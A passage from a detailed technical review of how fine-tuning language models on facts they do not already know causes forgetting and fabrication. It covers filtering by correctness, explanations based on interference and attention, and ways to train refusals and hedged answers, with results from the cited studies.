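With early stopping, the unfiltered natural mix did as well as MaybeKnown, the best single category. After 50 epochs, the natural mix had lost 1.7 points, while the MaybeKnown set had lost 0.4, which was not statistically significant.

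Long training on WeaklyKnown questions lowers accuracy, though less than long training on Unknown ones. After 50 epochs of training on WeaklyKnown questions alone, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.0% to 73.5%. After training on Unknown questions alone, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. For long training runs, it might therefore be sensible to keep a question only if at least one greedy answer is correct, which keeps the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown categories and drops WeaklyKnown and Unknown. This rule is inferred from the results for each category alone, because the comparison did not test HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions together.

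Filtering clearly reduced forgetting in this experiment, but the accuracy figures can't show whether it reduced fabrication. In a separate measurement, the model trained on the half-and-half set attempted every test question and never replied "I don't know".

### Newer models

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, partly because labelling the dataset was expensive. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Their full training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions of four types, and the filtered version had only the HighlyKnown questions. They tested the models on other HighlyKnown questions, which measures forgetting more directly than overall accuracy does because the base model had consistently answered these questions correctly.

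The smallest model scored 95.8% after training on known questions alone and 78.0% after training on the mixture. The two larger models scored 95% to 97% with known questions alone and 85% to 86% with the mixture. In the mixed run, the smallest model's accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown answers, and then levelled off. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of the loss but left the model nearly three points below the one trained on known questions alone.

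Kaplan and colleagues also found a cost to strict filtering. They tracked facts from the weaker categories in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of which appeared in training:

| Test category | Before fine-tuning | After known and Unknown questions | After HighlyKnown questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaybeKnown | 64% | 43% | about 60% |
| WeaklyKnown | 15–17% | about 14% | 4–5% |

Filtering preserved the model's recall of MaybeKnown facts but left it unable to recall most WeaklyKnown ones. The researchers suggest that training only on facts the model knows well reinforces a way of recalling them that works badly for facts it knows only weakly. They did not test this explanation.

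Whether this drawback matters depends on what users ask. In the development data for these four question types, 47% of questions were HighlyKnown, 32% MaybeKnown and only 5% WeaklyKnown. When the results are weighted by those shares, the filter is about 13 points ahead after long training. Its lead would shrink for a model used mainly for questions about obscure facts.

But early stopping may not always be enough. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when every training question of one type is unknown. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them in an extra round of pre-training and left the other 1,000 unknown, so they didn't have to estimate what the model knew.

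The baseline model trained on known facts of all four types. When the researchers replaced the birth-year questions with unknown ones, accuracy on birth years that the model had previously learned fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Replacing the questions of each other type caused a similar loss for that type. These models trained for three epochs, but after just one epoch the average fall was already 52% of the baseline accuracy. With real facts from EntityQuestions and three epochs, the average fall was 37%. Using a larger model did not prevent the loss, as the fall was 74% for a 32-billion-parameter model after one epoch on the invented people.

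This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for PaLM 2-S, which still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions at early stopping after training only on Unknown ones. Dang and colleagues trained for fixed numbers of epochs instead of using a development set to choose when to stop, but one epoch is already short. Facts learned in a brief extra round of pre-training may be easier to damage, but that would not explain the losses on EntityQuestions.

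Another experiment varied the number of unknown questions within a type. When the known questions of that type were kept in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once unknown questions dominated. When the known questions were removed, even a few unknown ones caused a severe drop. The overall share of unknown questions can therefore be misleading. A dataset that is only 5% unknown could still greatly reduce accuracy if that 5% includes every question of one type.

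It makes sense to break down the filter's results by question type and look first at types where the model fails almost every question. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much removing such a type would help, because the baseline replaced the unknown questions with known questions of the same type. Some of the measured loss may come from lacking those known questions.

All of these results concern answers of a few words. Becker and colleagues cite the PaLM 2-S experiment as evidence about whole examples in closed-book question answering, and cite other studies for long answers. Some evidence suggests that forgetting also happens with more ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training and 79.5% at the end, and the peak across their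 runs was 86.9%. They compared other remedies on this dataset but did not try the filter.

### What the model loses with the hard questions

The filter removes the questions that a model finds hardest, which may also be the ones with the most to teach. Early work on easy training data suggested that the loss would be small. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on either easy or hard questions and tested both on hard ones. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data could provide:

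Share recovered = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

Each term is accuracy on the hard test questions. If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do.

For Llama 2 70B, the share was usually between 70% and 100% on science questions, general-knowledge trivia and school mathematics. "Training" included both placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on 160 questions. The benefit weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On college-level science and mathematics, 8th-grade science examples recovered 74% and 3rd-grade science examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples are enough to draw out knowledge the model already has, which is also what the filter relies on.

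Training on easy examples could work better than training on hard ones when the hard ones had more labelling errors. In a test on high-school and college questions, easy data gave better results once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard answers were wrong. Filtering may help in the same way, since it also removes many questions with wrong gold answers.

However, most of these measures of difficulty were human, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. The correctness filter sorts questions by what a model can answer, which can produce a very different order. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used a method from educational testing in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with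 probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)). The resulting scores correlated only weakly with most human measures.

One study divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty. When the difference in difficulty was large, the benefit often disappeared, and some models did worse than they had without training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, models trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but their performance dropped quickly from the middle levels upwards.

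This fits the finding that HighlyKnown questions alone make a poor training set. It is weaker evidence about a lenient filter, which keeps questions from a wide range of difficulty. The difficulty scores also reflect thousands of models together, so the model being trained could still answer a question in the hardest level.

For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, some developers reverse the correctness filter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the creators of two reasoning datasets, LIMO and s1, discarded the problems that the base model could already solve. This is reasonable if a worked solution teaches a method that carries over to other problems, whereas learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't help a model locate another village.

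Even for reasoning, harder data is not always better. Liu and colleagues split 94,000 mathematics problems into three equal parts by the length of the reference solution, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each part. Training on the easy part gave a score of 61.1% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.3% for the medium part and 61.7% for the hard part. In another comparison, removing the hardest tenth of the training problems helped when the training set was small but hurt when it was large.

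They argue that easy problems don't prepare a model for harder ones, while a small number of very hard problems isn't enough for the model to learn from and can make it forget skills it had. More data makes the hard problems learnable, so the best difficulty rises with dataset size. A developer whose dataset mixes factual recall questions with reasoning problems should therefore apply the correctness filter to the recall questions and choose the reasoning problems by a different rule.

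## Why learning unknown answers causes errors

Fine-tuning on unknown facts can make a model get known facts wrong, and the argument from imitation doesn't explain why. The reason matters to a developer because it determines which unknown questions are worth removing. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations:

- Habit: as in the argument from imitation, the model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact. All unknown facts should then do about the same damage.
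- Capacity: the model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts and fall on all kinds of old ones.
- Interference: the model represents similar things in similar ways, so learning a fact about one place disturbs what it has stored about others like it. The damage should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

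More than one of these explanations can be true, and they may explain different errors. The best evidence for the habit explanation concerns fabricated answers, and the best evidence for interference concerns forgetting.

### Guessing on unfamiliar questions

According to the blind-guess theory of Kang and colleagues, a model will answer unfamiliar test questions with the same mix of answers it saw on unfamiliar training questions. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options. In the even version, the correct answers were split evenly among A, B, C and D. In the skewed version, the familiar questions kept this split, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

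Both models favoured the correct option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even version moved towards 25% for each option, while the model trained on the skewed version moved towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D. Ignorance alone can't explain a preference for B and C. The model must have learned it from the unfamiliar training questions, because the two versions differed only in those questions.

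The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. They called a question unfamiliar if the base model got more than six of 12 sampled answers wrong, and they compared three ways of labelling the training data:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
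| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mix of answers and "I don't know", in the same proportions as on familiar questions |

The last two training sets contained equally many refusals, so what mattered was which questions had them.

The same thing happened under reinforcement learning, where the model has no answers to copy and the scoring determines its default response. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when the scoring penalized declining as much as a wrong answer, and declined when there was no penalty for declining.

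Reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, also tended to give unfamiliar answers a default score. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones, so using it to train another model would reward fabrication.

These experiments are good evidence that unfamiliar training examples control how a model fabricates. They are weaker evidence for the filter, because every training set contained some unfamiliar questions. In the theory, the model's default comes from those questions, so the theory doesn't cover a training set without any. The definition of "unfamiliar" was also much broader than SliCK's "Unknown". A question that the base model answered correctly five times out of 12 counted as unfamiliar here, but a lenient filter would keep it.

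The tendency to guess may also begin before fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as a model started learning facts about the people in its training data, it also started making overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that a tiny set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination in chat models also predicts hallucination in the base models those chat models came from.

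If so, fine-tuning may mostly change whether a model expresses its uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, which made it much worse at declining unanswerable questions. But a probe trained on the original model's activations could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model. Sixty steps of training on examples that included refusals restored most of the lost performance at declining unanswerable questions.

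The questions in the probe test had false premises, so they were unanswerable for a different reason than "Where is Benedict located?" is. Shi and colleagues also did not compare training on known questions with training on unknown ones. The drop in honesty might come from training on any dataset without refusals, in which case filtering would not prevent it.

### Invented places and random identifiers

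To find out what causes forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places, varying the number of new facts from 1,000 to 1 million. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question template and the list of countries were the same for both.

In every run, the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly. But accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from its peak by 39 points with a million name-like places, and by 0 to 4 points with any number of identifiers.

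This is hard to explain by a general habit of answering without knowledge. The model had no more prior knowledge of Loc_fcfb46ee than of Bergadena, and training rewarded it for answering in both cases.

The result is also evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the 39-point loss, since a million identifiers should take up at least as much capacity as a million names. It doesn't show what happens in a model near its capacity. Each answer is one of about 200 countries, so it carries less than 8 bits of information, and a million answers probably use only a small part of the capacity of 1.5 billion parameters.

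Changing the answers had little effect on forgetting. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, again using a million facts, forgetting was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers.

They also tested whether forgetting rises gradually as the new places become more similar to real cities, by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the new places and of real cities, taken at the last layer before any fine-tuning. A cosine of 1 means two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

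| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model's representations of known places followed the same pattern. During the first epoch, they drifted by about 5% in both conditions, which the researchers attribute to learning the question format. The drift then stopped in the model learning identifiers but rose to about 11% in the one learning name-like places.

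One objection is that a habit of guessing could depend on what a question looks like. A model could learn to guess about strings that begin with "Loc_" without changing how it treats names, and a habit that spreads to similar questions would produce the same gradual rise. The wrong answers might distinguish the two explanations. If interference is the cause, a model that forgets where Milan is should tend to name the countries of the invented places most similar to Milan, whereas if the cause is a habit of guessing, its errors should follow the overall mix of countries in the training data.

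The experiment also can't separate similarity in meaning from similarity in spelling, because Bergadena both looks like a town and shares pieces of its name with real towns.

### How a new fact could disturb an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key, the vector that represents it inside the network. A matrix W links keys to answers and gives every possible answer a score. The network returns the answer with the highest score, which for Milan should be Italy.

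Training on a new fact changes W, and the change affects every subject whose key resembles the new one:

Change in an answer's score for the old subject = (size of the push towards or away from that answer) × (similarity of the two keys)

Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 5 for Bergadena. If Milan's key has a similarity of 0.7 to Bergadena's, the same update raises Greece's relative score for Milan by 3.5. If Italy led by only 3 for Milan, the network now answers that Milan is in Greece. With a similarity of 0.1, the increase would be only 0.5, and the network would still answer Italy.

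When a model learns many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel, but some random disturbance remains. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting a fact rises as this ratio falls:

m / (η √(S/d))

Here m is the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in a key. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old subject. More new facts, greater similarity and a higher learning rate increase forgetting, and a larger lead reduces it.

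The role of the lead fits the earlier finding that training on unknown questions reduced accuracy more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones. For MaybeKnown facts, the right answer presumably has only a small lead.

With the measured similarities, the formula wrongly predicts which condition causes more forgetting. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 invented names, S cannot exceed 10,000, because no squared similarity is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused at most 4 points and the names caused 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative, but they use it to predict exactly this, which condition will be worse. One possible explanation is that part of the measured similarity is common to almost all text. The countries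 were evenly balanced, so pushes along that common part would largely cancel.

The amount of forgetting also depends on how much of the new material the model learns. Kaplan and colleagues showed this by returning to real questions, half known and half unknown, and allowing only some of the weights to change:

| Weights allowed to change | Unknown training questions learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
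|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1% | 93.1% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers (down projection) | 9% | 91.8% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers (gate and up projections) | 24% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 94% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 95% | 78.0% |

This agrees with the finding that PaLM 2-S lost accuracy as it fitted unknown facts. But accuracy can also fall sooner. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on biographies of new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies reduced the final loss of accuracy but did not prevent the early fall.

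Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model begins fine-tuning with confident but wrong predictions about the new people, and that correcting these predictions damages its stored knowledge. Their models had only 44 million parameters (outside the embeddings) and trained only on biographies, so a large model may behave differently. Still, a low score on the unknown training questions doesn't guarantee that a model is unharmed.

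### Ignoring the name in the question

A model can also get a question wrong by paying too little attention to the name in it. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text when it produces the next token. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue that training on little-known facts teaches a model to rely on the type of question instead of the name. When a training question asks for an obscure person's occupation, the model can lower its loss by answering "actor" because that is a common answer.

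One experiment tested this with questions about countries, sports and occupations. The answer to every training question was USA, soccer or actor. One training set used well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, for which the answer was USA, and the other used obscure subjects with the same answers. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had learned only to give the three training answers would fail.

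Llama 2 7B scored 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects, 37.4% after training on the obscure ones, and 20.1% without fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap came from the less popular ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the names.

The theory uses a single-layer transformer whose answer depends partly on the name in the question and partly on the question type, with attention setting the balance. If the network has stored only a weak link between a name and its answer, training on that fact shifts attention towards the question type. All questions of that type share this shift, so the network starts to give less weight to every name, including those with strong links to their answers. The first facts it gets wrong are those with weak links. Training on facts with strong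 links shifts attention back towards the names.

Fine-tuning can also cause errors when the model has already seen the facts. In a simulation, Ghosal and colleagues included every fact in pre-training but made some much rarer than others. Fine-tuning on the rare facts gave worse results than fine-tuning on the common ones. A question about a rare fact could therefore pass a lenient correctness test and still do harm.

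In one experiment that resembles the filter, they ranked history questions from MMLU by how well the base model predicted the answers. Llama 2 7B scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half, 58.8% on the whole set and 55.6% on the lesser-known half. Dropping the lesser-known half therefore raised the score by 2.6 points, even though the researchers had tuned early stopping separately for each training set.

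Dang and colleagues found a similar shift of attention in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Attention to people's names fell along with accuracy as unknown questions of one type replaced known ones. Attention fell faster when no known questions of that type remained.

They then tried to show that attention was the cause by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. The penalty greatly reduced errors on the affected type and on real questions from EntityQuestions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, so the penalty can't have reduced those errors by restoring attention to names.

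Other evidence points to the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store many of their facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed while their models were forgetting. They also reproduced the main pattern of forgetting in a small network with no attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the feed-forward layers caused almost as much forgetting as training the whole model.

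These findings don't rule out a role for attention. The feed-forward layers affect what later attention layers receive, so attention patterns can change even if the attention weights don't. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training questions were well known, and under Ghosal and colleagues' theory, those questions would have kept attention on the names. Attention may matter most when most or all questions of a type are unknown.

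Errors also spread more easily between tasks with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about invented people, such as working out which field a person's degree subject belongs to. Using unknown people instead of known ones lowered performance on the same task by 25.6%. The researchers then wrote variants of each task and measured the average drop on those:

| Variant | Similar wording | Different wording |
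|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning | 16.6% | 5.9% |

Wording made a difference of 11 to 12 points, while meaning made a difference of about 1 or 2. Short factual questions are worded similarly, which may be why learning the locations of places made PaLM 2-S worse at naming founders.

### Forgetting and fabrication may have different causes

The experiment with identifiers is good evidence that habit is not the main cause of forgetting. But it measured only accuracy on facts the model already knew, so it can't show whether a model that has learned a million identifiers is more likely to invent a location for Benedict. Kang and colleagues' experiments show how a model responds to questions it can't answer, but not why it would forget Milan.

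To connect the two, a developer could train one model on name-like places and another on identifiers, then ask both about real places they don't know and let them decline to answer. If both models invented answers more often than before, habit would explain the fabrication even though interference explains the forgetting. If only the model trained on name-like places did so, fabrication and forgetting would probably share a cause, or the habit would spread only to questions that resemble the training data.

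### What this means for the filter

If interference is the problem, the correctness filter removes more questions than it needs to. It would remove unknown facts about both villages and part numbers, although part numbers probably resemble little that the model has stored. A developer could instead measure how similar the new subjects are to the ones users will ask about, and remove only questions about the most similar subjects. Stopping training before the model has learned the unknown answers should also prevent most of the damage, as it did for PaLM 2-S.

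If attention is the problem, the developer should look at each question type separately. Adding questions about well-known facts to a type that has none might work as well as removing the questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Ghosal and colleagues found that training on a random half of the data did only slightly worse than training on the most popular half, apparently because the random half contained enough well-known facts to offset the lesser-known ones.

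If the problem is that training teaches a model the habit of guessing, every rewarded guess does harm, whatever the subject. The filter should then be strict, because a question that the model gets right once in 170 attempts still mostly rewards guessing. This conflicts with the evidence on forgetting, where keeping only the questions that a model always gets right lowered its accuracy on less certain facts.

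Stopping training early enough to prevent forgetting may still leave a model with a habit of guessing. On Kang and colleagues' account, a model guesses blindly when it has not learned the answer to a question, and after a few epochs it has still not learned most of the answers it didn't know before training.

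## What to do with the questions the model fails

A filtered dataset has no examples of declining to answer, but a developer could write some using the questions the model failed in the test. The table shows five ways to treat "Where is Benedict located?", with wording made up for illustration.

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Drop the question | Nothing |
| Fixed refusal | "I don't know." |
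| Refusal written by the model | "I'm not sure where Benedict is. Several places may have that name." |
| Hedged answer | "Hubbard County. I am unsure." |
| Preference pair | "Hubbard County, Minnesota" ranked above "Texas" |

### Scoring a model that can decline

Accuracy counts a refusal as an error. Three other measures separate refusals from wrong answers:

- Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions attempted.
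- Recall is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answerable questions, meaning those the model could have got right.
- Over-refusal is the share of answerable questions that the model declines.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 600 of them answerable. Model A answers all of them and gets those 600 right. Model B refuses 300 questions, including 50 of the answerable ones, and otherwise gives the same answers as A.

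| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 550 |
| Wrong | 400 | 150 |
| Refused | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Precision | 60% | 79% |
| Recall | 100% | 92% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 8% |

A has higher accuracy, while B has higher precision. Precision alone is a poor guide, because a model that answered ten easy questions and refused the other 990 could score 100%. The choice between A and B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, A scores 600 − 400p and B scores 550 − 150p. B scores higher when p is above 0.2.

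Most benchmarks set p to zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a guess with any chance of being right then has a positive expected score, while a refusal scores zero, so refusing is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate a refusal below a fair answer containing a fabrication. A developer who uses accuracy to choose between two trained models will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses.

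Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the middle value, apparently by mistake.)

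In Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also argued against using accuracy as the main score, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call a test with stated penalties an "open rubric" evaluation, and they want to convert existing benchmarks to this form because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

One reply is that a model may not follow the rule it is given. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts of this kind for 11 frontier models. In one prompt, a wrong answer loses 100 points, so answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. A model can decline to answer some questions without obeying the threshold, a distinction made in the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). A developer can check whether a model obeys by asking the same questions at several thresholds. If the model follows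 the rule and judges its confidence well, it should refuse more as the threshold t rises, and its precision should stay above t.

### Fixed refusals

The simplest way to teach refusal is to keep the gold answers to the questions the model passes and replace the others with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on PaLM 2-S with their half-known, half-Unknown training set. They reported precision and the share of questions attempted, and multiplying the two gives the results for every 100 test questions:

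| Targets for Unknown questions | Training length | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Gold answers | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the refusals prevented about 35 wrong answers and about 7 correct ones, or five wrong answers for each correct one. They also made long training less harmful. Between early stopping and 50 epochs, the model trained on refusals lost 1.9 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 4.2 for the model trained on gold answers.

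The tradeoff can be much worse. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked each base model every training question once and counted a wrong answer as a failure. One version of the method replaced the answer to each failed question with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty. The table gives results per 100 test questions on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and on MMLU. The test questions came from the same subject areas as the training questions.

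| Model and test | Right after ordinary fine-tuning | Right after refusal training | Wrong after refusal training | Declined after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, ParaRel | 66.5 | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA 13B, MMLU | 43.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, MMLU | 33.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 90.4 |

On ParaRel, refusal training raised precision from 66.5% to 87.1%, but the model gave 28 fewer correct answers as well as 28 fewer wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's precision also rose on MMLU, but it declined nine questions in ten.

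The one-trial test may explain much of the loss on ParaRel. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model got 41.5% of the test questions right, and after refusal training it attempted 44%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 66.5%, so it could answer many questions after training that it had failed at first. R-Tuning would have labelled training questions like these as unknown and taught the model to refuse them.

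Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) got better results with a more lenient pass mark in *Alignment for Honesty*. They had the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answer each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times, and counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model to respond to known questions with one of its own correct answers, and to the rest with a fixed apology for not being able to answer.

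The researchers measured over-refusal as the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the new one declined. Their "prudence" score is the share of refusals among the questions that neither version answered correctly. All figures are percentages on TriviaQA:

| Method | Prudence | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that permits refusal, no training | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
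| Gold answers to all questions | 0 | 0 | 71.5 |
| Fixed refusals | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| Fixed refusals, with confidence stated in words on known questions | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| All ten samples kept, with each wrong one replaced by a refusal | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

Fixed refusals barely reduced accuracy compared with training on gold answers, though the accuracy figure is slightly too high because it counts responses that contain both a refusal and the correct answer as right. The training set also had fewer refusals than those in the other two experiments, since only about a quarter of the questions were unknown to the model. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the benefit came from the pass mark and how much from the smaller share of refusals.

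Keeping all ten samples gives the model a rough measure of how reliable it is on each question. If it answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, the training data contains nine correct answers and one refusal. This method produced the most refusals on questions the model couldn't answer but also, among the trained models, the most refusals on questions it could.

The wording of a fixed refusal matters too. R-Tuning's 16 expressions included "It is impossible to know" and "There is no public information available." When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, one of the trained models replied that it was impossible to know. That reply avoids naming a wrong city, but it is still false, because people know he died in Paris. It would be better to train the model to say only that it doesn't have the answer.

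### Refusals written by the model

Meta's developers had the model write its own refusals when they trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the procedure in six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers as correct or incorrect, using the passage as a reference.
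5. Have Llama 3 grade how informative the answers are.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Grading for informativeness identifies the questions on which the model makes specific false statements rather than vague ones. Using the model as its own grader is not entirely circular, because the grader can check each answer against the passage.

Because the questions come from the pre-training data, nobody has to write questions or gold answers, and the model has already seen the text that answers each question. Some failures may therefore involve facts the model has stored but can't recall, and training it to refuse those questions could discourage it from trying. The pre-training text is sometimes wrong, so the developers also collected a small labelled dataset on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

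The report does not separately measure the effect of this procedure. It shows that a major developer chose to relabel failed questions instead of just dropping them, but not whether refusals written by the model work better than a fixed sentence. The likely advantage of model-written refusals is variety, since they can include details about what is uncertain and where to look.

### Hedged answers

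A hedged target keeps the gold answer and adds a statement of doubt. In the main version of R-Tuning, each training example follows the answer with the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The example ends with "I am sure" if the base model answered the original question correctly and "I am unsure" if it didn't. When using the trained model, the developer adds the same question after its answer and measures the probability of each ending.

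Zhang and colleagues scored this version by ranking answers from most to least confident and averaging precision down the ranking. A score of 100 means every correct answer ranked above every wrong one. For LLaMA 13B on MMLU, R-Tuning scored 68.9 and ordinary fine-tuning 51.9. On ParaRel, the scores were much closer, at 94.4 and 94.0. For LLaMA 7B on ParaRel questions from new subject areas, R-Tuning scored 74.6, lower than ordinary fine-tuning at 78.1.

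They also tried sorting the questions without gold answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed their entropy, which is higher the more the answers differ. The half of the questions with the highest entropy got "I am unsure". This usually worked at least as well as grading the answers, although for LLaMA 13B on MMLU the score fell to 66.0.

Unlike a refusal, a hedged answer still trains the model on "Hubbard County", so the model can still learn the new fact and disturb similar facts it has already stored. R-Tuning trained for only one epoch, which leaves little time for that damage. With longer training, hedging would probably do more to reduce fabrication than to prevent forgetting.

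Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding confidence statements only to known questions and using a plain refusal for the rest. A target might begin "I'm about 90% confident" if nine of the ten sampled answers were right. The benefit was greatest on questions unlike those used in training. The model trained with fixed refusals but no confidence statements declined 34% of questions about scientific papers too recent for it to know, while the model also trained to state its confidence declined 80%. The second model also had a lower over-refusal rate on a set of questions it was very likely to know, at 3.6% compared with 8.0%.

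A developer can also keep the confidence estimate out of the answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of added weights and an output layer to produce a confidence score, partly because retraining the whole model for honesty can harm its question answering. After training, the developer can choose the score below which the model refuses to answer, and can set it higher for medical questions than for film trivia.

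### Training on the failures instead

Some researchers do the reverse of the correctness filter and train mainly on what the model doesn't know. *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues, 2024) used preference training, in which a model learns to make one answer more likely and another less likely. The model produced both answers itself.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 5,780 questions about 1,000 Wikipedia articles. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the model answered each question ten times with the relevant passage in the prompt and ten times without it. It also gave one greedy answer with the passage, and this answer became the preferred one. The rejected answer was whichever of the ten answers without the passage most strongly contradicted the preferred answer.

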